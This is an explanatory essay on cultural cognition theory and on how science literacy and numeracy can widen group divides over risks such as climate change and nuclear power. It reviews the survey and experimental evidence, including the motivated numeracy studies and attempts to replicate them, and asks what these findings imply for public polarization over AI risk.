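# Science literacy, trust in science and polarization over AI risk

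## What cultural cognition predicts and how it is measured

People who know more science do not always agree more about what is dangerous. On some issues, two people with different ideas of how society should work disagree more if both do well on a science quiz than if both do badly. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known case, climate change in the United States. The pattern is puzzling because public disagreement over science usually seems to come from a lack of information, so one would expect it to fade as people learn more.

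Cultural cognition, one explanation for polarization, is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups one belongs to. The Cultural Cognition Project, a group of scholars that includes the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, applies the idea to disputed matters of fact, such as whether gun control makes a society safer. In the newer case of artificial intelligence, many of the people who build AI systems have warned that the technology could do severe harm, but it is unclear whether a better-informed public would agree about those warnings or divide over them.

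### Two accounts of disagreement about risk

The rival view, the science comprehension thesis, holds that people misjudge risks because they lack scientific knowledge or reasoning skill. On this view, the public relies on fast, intuitive judgment (which psychologists call System 1) when assessing the evidence requires slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Intuition works well enough in daily life but tends to make people underrate remote and abstract dangers.

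Kahan and colleagues drew two predictions from the thesis. First, people with more knowledge and skill should worry more about a risk that scientists take seriously. Second, the gap between cultural groups should shrink as knowledge rises. If siding with one's group is only a shortcut for people who cannot weigh the evidence themselves, those who can should rely on it less.

Cultural cognition grew out of *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan explains their argument that calling an activity dangerous invites restrictions on it and blame for the people who engage in it, so everyone has a stake in which activities count as dangerous. People who admire commerce and industry have a reason to doubt that commerce and industry harm the environment, while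 people who see them as a source of injustice have a reason to believe it. Douglas and Wildavsky explained such beliefs by how they support a group's way of life, while Kahan and his collaborators look for psychological processes in individuals.

Cultural cognition alone predicts a gap in beliefs between groups. Predicting that the gap persists or widens among more knowledgeable people requires a further assumption, that people use their knowledge and skill to find evidence for their group's position and explain away the rest. Kahan and colleagues offered this assumption as a provisional interpretation of their own results and wanted experiments to test it. Amplification is a gap in beliefs between worldview or party groups that is wider among people with more science literacy or numeracy. It is direct evidence against the second prediction of the science comprehension thesis, but weaker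 evidence for any particular account of people's motives, since other processes might produce the same pattern.

### Worldview, party and ideology

A cultural worldview is a person's position on two scales. The first, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, measures whether they think authority and goods should follow rank and fixed social roles. Agreeing with the item "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a respondent toward the hierarchical end. The second, from individualism to communitarianism, measures whether they think people should look after themselves or society should secure the common welfare, even at some cost to individual choice. A typical item is "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." The short version of the questionnaire has six items per scale, three worded toward each end.

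An earlier questionnaire by Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, had a separate scale for each worldview. A respondent could therefore score as both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian, and Kahan objects that the theory makes no definite prediction for such a person. Two continuous scales avoid this by placing each respondent at a single point.

Researchers most often compare two of the map's four quarters: hierarchical individualists, who score in the upper half of the sample on both hierarchy and individualism, and egalitarian communitarians, who score in the lower half on both. The theory predicts that the first group will play down environmental and technological risks and the second will stress them. It predicts that the other two groups, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, will clash mainly over other matters, such as public health and social deviance.

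Worldview and politics overlap only partly. Among the 1,540 American adults whom Kahan and colleagues surveyed in 2010, identification with the Republican Party had a correlation of 0.48 with hierarchy and 0.23 with individualism, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and identified as slightly conservative, while the average egalitarian communitarian leaned Democratic and identified as slightly liberal. Neither group was strongly partisan on average. Yet the two worldview scales accounted for 31 percent of the variation in concern about climate change, compared with 24 percent for party and ideology together. *Key Insight* (2011), a Cultural Cognition Project blog post, treats worldview and ideology as indicators of one underlying disposition that nobody observes directly. If that is right, the worldview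 scales measure the same disposition as ideology, but more precisely.

Most surveys about AI use the blunter measure. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), for instance, cites Douglas and Wildavsky's theory but relies on demographic and ideological variables from a Pew Research Center survey. According to another of the project's *Key Insight* posts, party labels lose little information when a conflict runs from left to right. They lose more in other conflicts because Republican identification rises with both hierarchy and individualism. If AI set hierarchical communitarians against egalitarian individualists, these two correlations would work against each other, and a question about party would capture only part of the division. A small partisan gap over AI could therefore coexist with a larger gap between worldviews.

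The choice is harder outside the United States. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020), a study of attitudes toward immigration, used the worldview scales because American questions about party and ideology fit European politics badly. But Kahan suspects that his scales would perform poorly in translation. He developed them with American subjects, and Douglas herself said they felt American, particularly in how they represent hierarchy.

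### Science literacy, numeracy and their stand-ins

Science literacy is knowledge of basic scientific facts and methods. Researchers measure it with a quiz, usually using questions from the US National Science Foundation. One is the true-or-false statement "Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria." Half of American adults correctly answered "false" in 2018, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020). Kahan and colleagues used eight such questions, all about facts. Their respondents got 5.9 right on average, so the quiz separates the poorly informed from the rest better than it separates the well informed from one another. Later scales add questions about method, such as what a control group is for.

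Mathematical problems measure numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, and 12 percent of the 2010 sample answered correctly. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The hardest of the fourteen problems, which only 3 percent got right, concerned a mammogram. Of 100 women, 10 have a tumor and the test detects 9 of them, but it also gives a false alarm for 9 of the 90 healthy women. So 18 women test positive and 9 of them have a tumor, which means that a woman who tests positive has a one in two chance of having one.

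The two cultural groups scored similarly on science literacy and numeracy. Hierarchical individualists averaged 6.3 on the eight science questions and egalitarian communitarians 6.0. On the fourteen numeracy problems, they averaged 8.0 and 7.5 respectively. Their disagreement over a risk therefore does not come from a large difference in knowledge or skill.

Surveys without a quiz often use education as a rough substitute for science literacy. The two are related, but a degree in law or literature may involve very little science. In the National Science Board's figures, 88 percent of people with a graduate or professional degree answered the antibiotics question correctly, compared with 16 percent of those without a high school diploma. But a third of those with a graduate or professional degree gave the wrong answer when asked whether electrons are smaller than atoms.

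AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, as distinct from general science literacy. Some researchers test it, and others ask people to rate themselves. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did both with 288 practicing and trainee teachers in Taiwan. One self-rating item asked how much they agreed with the statement "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." One test item asked which of four classroom tasks suits a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new designs for game characters. The self-ratings and test scores had little relation to each other.

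*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three other studies and found a correlation of only .055 between tested and self-rated AI literacy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.047 to .156. The exact figure deserves little weight because all three studies came from one research program and used the same family of self-rating questionnaires. But faulty tests do not seem to explain the weak correlation. In one of the studies, scores on a 51-question AI test correlated at .58 with another test of AI knowledge and at .04 with self-ratings. A survey that finds less worry about AI among people who say they understand it is therefore measuring their confidence, or perhaps their familiarity with AI, rather than their knowledge.

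### Main effects and interactions

"The effect of literacy on worry" can mean whether more literate people worry more or less on average, which statisticians call a main effect, or whether the gap between groups differs with literacy, which they call an interaction. The invented averages below, on a scale of concern from 0 to 10, show how different the two answers can be.

| | Low literacy | High literacy |
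|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 6 | 8 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 5 | 3 |
| Average, if the groups are of equal size | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gap between the groups | 1 | 5 |

Literacy has no main effect here, since the average is 5.5 in both columns. But the gap grows from 1 point to 5, and this interaction of 4 points is amplification. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss it and conclude that knowledge makes no difference. If the highly literate groups instead averaged 8 and 7, literacy would have a main effect of 2 points and no interaction, because both groups would worry more and the gap would stay at 1. For a risk that experts take seriously, the science comprehension thesis predicts a higher average and a smaller gap at high literacy than at low literacy.

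Researchers usually estimate both quantities at once with a regression. Let *L* be −½ for low and +½ for high literacy, and let *W* be −½ for egalitarian communitarians and +½ for hierarchical individualists. The table then corresponds to

concern = 5.5 + 0 × *L* − 3 × *W* − 4 × *L* × *W*

The coefficient on *L* is the main effect of literacy, and the coefficient on the product *L* × *W* is the interaction. The gap between the groups equals 3 + 4*L*, so it is 1 point at low literacy and 5 at high literacy. The gap can widen even when both groups worry less as literacy rises, if worry falls much more in the group that was already less worried.

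Real interactions are much smaller than this invented one. Kahan and colleagues warn that studies with modest samples tend to miss them, so a small survey that finds no amplification is only weak evidence against it. Surveys of this kind also compare people who already differ in literacy, and who may differ in other ways, rather than following the same people as they learn.

### Expert warnings about AI

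An expert AI risk warning is a public statement by AI researchers or developers that AI could cause severe harm, up to human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023) contains the historical example, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no argument or policy proposal.

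By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it once companies automate AI research. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. It does not ask for an immediate halt.

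The difference may affect how people receive the two warnings. In an earlier study by the Cultural Cognition Project, people with hierarchical and individualistic worldviews were more willing to credit information about global warming when they heard that the solution was nuclear power than when they heard that it was stricter antipollution measures. Similarly, individualists might resist a request for government tools to slow an industry more than a bare statement of danger, though the climate result cannot establish this for AI.

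AI also complicates the first prediction of the science comprehension thesis. AI experts disagree about how serious the danger is, so it is unclear whether better-informed members of the public should worry more or less. The second prediction is less affected, because the thesis still implies that knowledge should bring the cultural groups closer together, whichever way it moves people on average.

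## The climate finding and the issues on which it recurs

The best-known evidence of amplification comes from a single survey in January 2010, in which Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults, all members of a standing online panel, about climate change and nuclear power. Respondents rated how much risk each posed "to human health, safety, or prosperity", from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The average rating for climate change was 5.7.

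For most of their analysis, the researchers combined the eight science questions and fourteen numeracy problems into one 22-question measure of literacy. The two scores are too closely correlated for a regression to separate their effects reliably. The main results therefore cannot show whether knowledge of facts or skill with numbers matters more.

### Concern about climate change

In the sample as a whole, people with higher science literacy and numeracy were slightly less concerned about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. According to a Cultural Cognition Project post, less concerned people answered 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly on average, and more concerned people answered 12.3. The science comprehension thesis predicts that the more concerned group would score higher, but the difference is too small to help explain the public dispute.

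Worldview mattered far more. On a ten-point scale, hierarchical individualists rated climate change 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. This gap was largest among the most literate people, although under the science comprehension thesis it should have been smallest among them. Concern rose slightly with literacy among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of +0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12).

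Both correlations are very small. Squaring them shows that quiz scores account for 0.6 percent of the variation in worry among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4 percent among hierarchical individualists. Knowing a hierarchical individualist's quiz score would hardly help anyone guess how worried that person was. The cultural groups disagreed strongly at every level of science literacy and somewhat more at the highest levels, so accounts of the study that describe literacy as driving Americans apart over the climate overstate its effect.

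### The regression

A regression of the kind introduced earlier shows how much the gap grows. With a single worldview scale, the equation is

risk = *b*₀ + *b*₁*W* + *b*₂*L* + *b*₃*WL*

*W* is worldview and *L* is literacy, both in standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread). Let *W* = −1 stand for a fairly typical egalitarian communitarian and *W* = +1 for a fairly typical hierarchical individualist. Subtracting the predicted risk rating at *W* = +1 from the one at *W* = −1 gives

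gap = −2*b*₁ − 2*b*₃*L*

With the invented values *b*₁ = −0.5 and *b*₃ = −0.1, the gap is 1 + 0.2*L*, so it grows from 0.8 at low literacy (*L* = −1) to 1.2 at high literacy (*L* = +1). If *b*₃ were +0.1, the gap would shrink from 1.2 to 0.8, as the science comprehension thesis predicts.

The coefficient *b*₂ does not affect the gap between the groups, but it does affect how each group's concern changes as the gap widens. An extra standard deviation of literacy changes a person's concern by *b*₂ + *b*₃*W*. If *b*₂ is zero, concern rises by 0.1 among egalitarian communitarians and falls by 0.1 among hierarchical individualists. If *b*₂ is −0.3, concern falls by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.4 in the second. The gap is the same in both cases. Literacy pushes the groups in opposite directions only when *b*₃ is larger than *b*₂ in absolute value, and several disputes about this research depend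 on whether amplification requires the groups to move in opposite directions.

Kahan and colleagues entered hierarchy and individualism as separate terms, each with its own interaction. For climate change, the coefficients were −0.46 for hierarchy, −0.30 for individualism and −0.04 for literacy, and the interactions were −0.05 and −0.02. Converted back to the 0 to 10 rating, the coefficients for both risks imply roughly the following.

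| | Climate change | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups at low literacy | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Gap between the groups at high literacy | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Change from low to high literacy, egalitarian communitarians | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Change from low to high literacy, hierarchical individualists | −0.7 | −2.2 |

The table compares people one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales, so its climate gaps are larger than the difference between the two group averages. On climate change, the gap is about a fifth larger at high literacy than at low literacy, mostly because hierarchical individualists with high literacy worry less than those with low literacy.

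Even with 1,540 respondents, the interactions for climate change were only narrowly significant at the 5 percent level when the researchers tested them together. Adding them to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from 30 to 31 percent. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that the gap does not shrink among scientifically literate people than that it grows. A gap that does not shrink is enough to count against the science comprehension thesis.

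### Nuclear power and other risks

More scientifically literate people worried less about nuclear power, whatever their worldview. Literacy alone accounted for 9 percent of the variation in concern, compared with about 1 percent for climate change. But concern fell about twice as fast with literacy among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups still widened. Someone who thinks the public exaggerates the dangers of nuclear power could say that the science comprehension thesis is right that literacy brings average concern closer to the truth, but wrong that it narrows the gap.

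Nuclear power may be a better model for AI than climate change. Knowledge could make people calmer or more worried about AI overall while also dividing them. A researcher who looked only for groups moving in opposite directions would miss this.

Kahan and colleagues also replaced worldview with party and ideology, using a combined measure of concern about both risks. The gap between liberals and conservatives widened with literacy. When the model included both party and ideology, party predicted concern more strongly, but its interaction with literacy was too small to distinguish from zero. A survey about AI could therefore find that the gap between Democrats and Republicans doesn't widen with literacy, yet miss a gap between liberals and conservatives that does.

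In a later survey of 2,000 Americans, the Cultural Cognition Project found a similar pattern for fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock. The pattern also appeared for the risks of legalizing marijuana and prostitution, where the opposing groups were hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. Amplification therefore extends beyond environmental risks and beyond one pair of worldviews. However, the evidence is smoothed curves rather than formal tests, and on prostitution the gap between the groups seemed to narrow again among people with the highest scores.

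### Six issues in the General Social Survey

A stronger check comes from Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), who did not write the questions they analyzed. *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. They chose six issues on which they could compare people's answers with the scientific evidence. They measured identity with a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and a three-point scale on which people described their religion as liberal, moderate or fundamentalist.

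They measured knowledge by highest level of schooling, whether a person had taken science in both high school and college, and an 11-point science literacy score. Six issues, two kinds of identity and three measures of knowledge gave 36 possible interactions. They counted only results that were significant at the 1 percent level. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. They found sixteen, all showing a wider gap among people with more knowledge or education.

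The table below shows the political results.

| Issue | Respondents | Divided by ideology? | Wider with science literacy? | Wider with science courses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | 141 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | No | No | No |

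Each step toward the conservative end of the scale lowered the odds that a person accepted human evolution, and lowered them by about a further 24 percent among people who had taken science in both high school and college. The political gap over the Big Bang widened with schooling and science courses but not with literacy scores, which is a reason not to treat the three measures as interchangeable.

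The climate result comes from only 141 people, because few respondents received all the necessary questions. The estimated interaction with science literacy was several times stronger than the one for stem cell research. This is probably an overestimate, since in a small sample only an unusually large estimate can pass a strict significance threshold. The finding agrees in direction with the survey of 1,540 people but adds little to it. The results for stem cells and evolution are more useful because their samples were much larger.

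Religious fundamentalists were less likely to accept the scientific view of nanotechnology, but this divide was no wider among people who scored higher on any of the three measures of knowledge. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that some religious groups had taken positions on nanotechnology without publicizing them enough for most people to know them, however well educated. On this explanation, a gap in beliefs grows with knowledge only if people know which side their group is on.

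The study also used short tests of knowledge about nanotechnology and the polar regions, the second as its measure for climate change. The political and religious gaps were no wider among people who scored higher on either test. This is weak evidence because the climate sample was small, but it is a reason not to assume that knowledge of a particular technology is related to polarization in the same way as general science literacy.

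The survey measured trust in science by asking whether people had a great deal of confidence, only some or hardly any in those running the scientific community. People with more confidence were more likely to accept the scientific consensus on all six issues. For climate change, the evidence is a simple correlation of 0.14, because respondents who took the science literacy test were not asked about trust. Unlike knowledge, trust did not interact with political or religious identity at the 1 percent threshold, so it was associated with acceptance to about the same degree among liberals and conservatives. These results don't show whether trust in scientists works this way for AI, where scientists themselves disagree.

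Some of the survey's questions also covered two issues at once. The one about stem cells combined the value of the research with whether the government should fund it. The questions about evolution and the Big Bang gave people no way to separate what scientists think from what they themselves believe.

That last problem can change the result. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan gave 2,000 Americans an 18-question test of science comprehension, which included the statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with an average score, about 80 percent of the less religious said this was true, compared with about 30 percent of the more religious. Acceptance rose with comprehension among the less religious but not among the more religious. When the statement began with the words "According to the theory of evolution", the difference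 between the two groups disappeared. Religious people with high scores knew what the theory says but did not accept it. People's professed beliefs can therefore diverge more as comprehension rises, even when they agree about what scientists have concluded.

### When knowledge should divide people

Kahan expects knowledge to divide people only on issues with a divisive cultural meaning, where a position has become a sign of loyalty to one group and opposition to another. He argues in *What is the “science of science communication”?* (2015) that such issues are rare. Americans do not split along cultural lines over artificial sweeteners, medical x-rays or the magnetic fields around power lines, though few understand the science of any of these.

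His explanation is that nobody can check most of what science has established, so people rely on recognizing who knows what. Many Americans think antibiotics kill viruses, but they still go to the doctor when they are sick and take what the doctor prescribes. People can judge who is knowledgeable most easily among others like themselves. Relying on their own group usually does no harm, because every large cultural group includes people who understand science, and a group that kept misleading its members about things that affect their well-being would not last long. The most science-literate people should be the best at recognizing expertise, so on an ordinary issue they should agree with one another, and with the evidence, more than other people do.

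Once climate change takes on a divisive meaning, a person's opinion about it may affect their friendships, though it has no effect on the climate. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a worker at an Oklahoma City oil refinery whose coworkers might shun anyone who expressed anxiety about climate change. That risk gives scientifically literate people a reason to use their skill to defend their group's position.

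The condition makes the theory hard to test. Its defenders can say that an issue had a divisive meaning if knowledge widens the gap and that it lacked one if knowledge does not, so the theory would fit any result. The discussion of nanotechnology and genetically modified food comes close to this, since the explanation for the missing amplification came after the result.

Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing in some other way whether an issue is divisive before they look at the interaction. They could measure the average gap between groups, *b*₁ in the equation, in an earlier or separate sample. They could also ask people whether the issue divides the parties, or check whether the leaders of opposing groups have taken public positions on it. A large average gap does not guarantee amplification. In the invented example, *b*₁ could be −0.5 while *b*₃ was +0.1, and the groups would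 then converge as literacy rose. So the prediction that amplification will appear on the issues with the largest average gaps could be false.

Each of these measures is imperfect, since a gap can exist for reasons other than loyalty, such as differences in income or religious doctrine, and people can be wrong about what divides their country. But once researchers commit to a measure, the theory would fail if the most literate people were no further apart than others on an issue that scored as divisive, or if they were further apart on one that did not.

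A survey finding that polarization over AI risk does not increase with science literacy would not refute cultural cognition if AI had not yet become a mark of group loyalty. The same finding would refute the theory, or at least count against it, if researchers had already shown that AI was such a mark.

### A wider set of issues

Most research on amplification has focused on a few famous controversies. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, argue that this has given a misleading view of the general pattern. They studied 17 issues, including global warming, vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy, the heritability of IQ and the gender wage gap. In a pilot study, a separate group of Americans had judged all 17 politically divisive, though some much more than others. The researchers then surveyed two larger online samples, of 691 and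 1,018 people.

Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions on most of the issues. Global warming and whether sex is binary were the only two on which ideology and party both had a correlation above 0.2 with beliefs in both samples. People disagreed a lot about the other issues, but more within the parties than between them.

Basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of whether people accepted the positions that the researchers classed as scientific. Scores on 12 factual questions correlated with overall acceptance at 0.36 in one sample and 0.37 in the other. The correlations for ideology were −0.14 and −0.15, with conservatives accepting those positions slightly less often. But ideology predicted beliefs better than knowledge did on global warming, evolution, the Big Bang and whether sex is binary, where liberals were closer to the scientific position. Knowledge was the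 better predictor on the other 13 issues taken together.

Pennycook and colleagues also looked for amplification. Instead of science literacy, they measured reasoning, combining scores for problems with a tempting wrong answer, willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, and resistance to profound-sounding nonsense. Reasoning interacted with party on 12 of the 17 issues. But the researchers set a stricter standard, arguing that if people use their reasoning to defend their party's position, better reasoning should go with more acceptance of the scientific position in one party and less in the other. They found this pattern in only 3 of 34 tests, those for global warming, evolution and the Big Bang in the larger sample. Usually, better reasoning went with more acceptance in one party and made no difference in the other.

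Their standard makes sense as a test of that motive, since a flat line in one party could have many causes, but it is too strict as a test of amplification. Nuclear power would have failed it in the 2010 survey because concern fell in both groups, even though the gap between them grew by more than a point.

Their figures fit Kahan's condition better than their conclusion suggests. The table below uses the smaller sample. The first column of numbers gives the correlation between Republican identification and accepting the scientific position, so a negative number means Democrats accepted it more. The other two columns give the correlation between reasoning and acceptance within each party.

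| Issue | Republican identification | Reasoning, Democrats | Reasoning, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.45 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Gender wage gap | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Whether sex is binary | −0.33 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Evolution | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| The Big Bang | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Vaccine safety | −0.12 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

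The top five rows are the issues with the widest party divides. On each, better reasoners were more likely to accept the scientific position if their party already leaned toward it. In the other party, reasoning ability made little or no difference, so the parties were further apart among good reasoners. On vaccines and genetically modified food, where the parties were close, better reasoners in both parties were more likely to accept the scientific position.

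The second sample allows a rough test that avoids circularity, using the smaller sample to identify the divisive issues and the larger one to look for amplification. All five issues show the same pattern in the larger sample. On the gender wage gap, for example, the correlation between reasoning and acceptance was 0.02 among Democrats and 0.32 among Republicans. This gives some support to Kahan's condition, but the researchers did not plan the comparison. They also kept everyone in the larger sample, although nearly half failed at least one attention check.

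Two results point the other way. One item, on whether some transgender people later reverse their transition, divided the parties moderately in the larger sample, yet better reasoning lowered agreement by about the same amount in both parties. The researchers suspect that people read the item in different ways. More importantly, the pilot ratings of divisiveness did not predict where better reasoning would widen the gap between the parties. The raters had judged all 17 issues divisive and were wrong about many of them. Public impressions of what is controversial therefore seem to be a poor guide to where amplification will appear, and the actual gap between groups a better one.

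Pennycook and colleagues conclude that teaching basic science would increase acceptance of science on most issues. Their correlations cannot establish that, since people who know more science differ from others in many ways. But the correlations do show that amplification is an exception, which is also Kahan's view. The remaining disagreement is mainly about why amplification happens on the exceptional issues, which the same researchers studied in two experiments on climate change.

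### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* extends it to attitudes toward immigration in Trento, a city in northern Italy. The researchers invited a random sample of 2,008 residents in the spring of 2019, and 551 (27 percent) completed the survey. The researchers averaged each respondent's answers to 13 questions about immigration into a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more favorable views. Respondents also took short tests of numeracy, economics and science.

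The equation has the same form as before, except that worldview takes only two values. The researchers averaged all 12 worldview items into one scale and split it near the middle, which put 214 people on the egalitarian communitarian side and 334 on the hierarchical individualist side. This simplifies the theory considerably, because it forces hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists into one of these two groups.

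On all three tests, the gap was wider among people with higher scores. In the regression for science literacy, each additional correct answer raised an egalitarian communitarian's score by about 0.09 points and a hierarchical individualist's by about 0.01. The predicted gap was therefore about 0.4 points among people with five correct answers out of ten and about 0.8 among people with ten. Few people scored as low as five (the average was 8.4), so the estimate for low scorers is less certain.

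The study's abstract describes highly literate hierarchical individualists as more concerned about immigration, but the fitted line for that group is nearly flat. The gap widens almost entirely because egalitarian communitarians who knew more had more favorable views. In the American climate data, most of the movement was among hierarchical individualists. The theory does not explain why knowledge should move different groups on the two issues.

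Immigration also differs from climate change in that attitudes toward it depend on values as well as facts, so there is no scientific consensus on which knowledgeable people ought to converge. The Trento study shows that amplification can occur in another country and on a social question, but it cannot show that knowledge led anyone away from the evidence. *Truth over identity?* (2022) tested cultural cognition on climate change with data from 23 countries, most of them European, and found that it replicated only weakly. American politics may therefore explain much of the size of the American divide over climate, and a pattern that appears among Americans on AI may not appear elsewhere.

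## Why knowledge might widen a divide

These surveys cannot show that knowledge itself widens the divide over climate change. People who do well on a science quiz also tend to have more schooling and probably follow the news more closely, and either could widen the divide by itself.

If knowledge or skill does help widen the divide, it could do so in at least four ways. The first is Kahan's explanation that people reason to defend their identity, and more skilled reasoners do this better.

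Alternatively, knowledgeable people may rely more on their prior beliefs about the issue itself. Someone who has read ten studies that found a policy fails has good reason to doubt an eleventh study that finds it works, whether or not their friends care about the policy.

Knowledgeable people may also have a better idea of what their group thinks. People have to hear their party's line on nuclear waste before they can adopt it, and those who read enough to do well on a science quiz are more likely to have heard it. This explanation doesn't require defensive reasoning, because people could be copying their group.

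The remaining possible explanation is overconfidence. People who know a fair amount may overrate their ability to judge evidence and so stick to their first interpretation of it.

All four could produce the same survey result. An experiment can better distinguish them, because researchers can randomly assign the evidence each person sees.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). In the spring of 2013, 1,111 American adults solved nine numeracy problems, getting 3.7 right on average, and then read a small table of results. Some saw results from a trial of a new cream for skin rashes, while others saw a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. One version of the gun table looked like this:

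| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to have a decrease in crime or an increase than cities without one. Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, where 223 is much larger than 75, and conclude that bans are associated with rising crime. But crime also rose in most of the cities without a ban, so the top row means little on its own. Others look only at the first column and notice that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and only 107 without, but the table has more than twice as many cities with a ban.

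The correct method is to compare proportions. Crime fell in 25 percent of the cities with a ban (75 of 298) and 16 percent of the cities without one (21 of 128). Crime was therefore more likely to fall in cities with a ban, so both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

The researchers kept the four numbers the same for everyone but switched the column headings for half the participants. With the headings switched, crime rose in 25 percent of cities with a ban and 16 percent of cities without one, so the correct answer is that cities with a ban were more likely to have an increase. They did the same with the skin cream table. Each person saw only one of the four tables.

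Overall, 59 percent of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many took a shortcut. On the skin cream tables, people with higher numeracy did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. Among people who solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, 75 percent read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57 percent read the gun table correctly.

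People did better on the gun tables when the correct answer suited their politics. Using a regression, Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage for fairly typical liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans at 25 percentage points among people who got three numeracy problems right and 45 points among those who got seven right. The 20-point difference is the motivated numeracy effect, a form of amplification. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true figure could have been as small as 4 points or as large as 36.

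Nearly all of the increase came from tables with a welcome answer. When the data showed that crime had risen under the ban, conservative Republicans with high numeracy were 21 points more likely to see this than those with low numeracy. When the data showed that crime had fallen, liberal Democrats with high numeracy were 32 points more likely to see it than those with low numeracy. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantage was only 3 points for the Republicans and 11 for the Democrats, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

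Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people's first impressions of the data. Suppose the data show that bans reduce crime, but mental shortcuts suggest the opposite. A liberal does not want to believe that first impression and looks again, but finds the correct answer only if good with numbers. A conservative likes the first impression and stops there, however numerate.

In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) object that nobody in this account distorts evidence. The liberal who looks again does the arithmetic correctly, while the conservative doesn't do it. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of evidence to suit one's identity, but here the motive affects only whether people calculate.

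Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Highly numerate people often did the calculation for the skin cream, where nothing threatened them, so the absence of a threat cannot fully explain why they skipped it for guns. Perhaps they sensed that a closer look might turn up an unwelcome result. If Glüer-Pagin and Spectre are right, even a reliable motivated numeracy effect would support only the claim that people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, which is more modest than Kahan's claim.

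### Attempts to repeat the result

*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reported an early failure to replicate the effect. The study gave 76 Brown University undergraduates several data problems each. The students did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but this advantage was about the same for those with high numeracy (25 points) and low numeracy (26 points).

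The blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) includes an email in which Kahan complained to Ballarini and Sloman that their study differed from his in sample size and in the spread of numeracy and political views. He had a point, since only 1 percent of the students called themselves conservative, they solved an average of 6.25 of nine numeracy problems, and the test for the effect used 55 of the students. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that their sample might have been too small to detect the effect.

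Kahan and his coauthor Ellen Peters made a broader version of this argument in a 2017 reply to their critics. They said that testing the effect requires a large sample representative of ordinary Americans, and that failures to find it might be due to small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a test to meet this objection. They recruited 2,355 Americans from AmeriSpeak, a randomly sampled panel meant to represent the population, and one of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They published their analysis plan in advance. Every participant read a political table, compared with only about half of the 1,111 in the original study. Each table used the same four numbers as the original and covered one of five topics: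 gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

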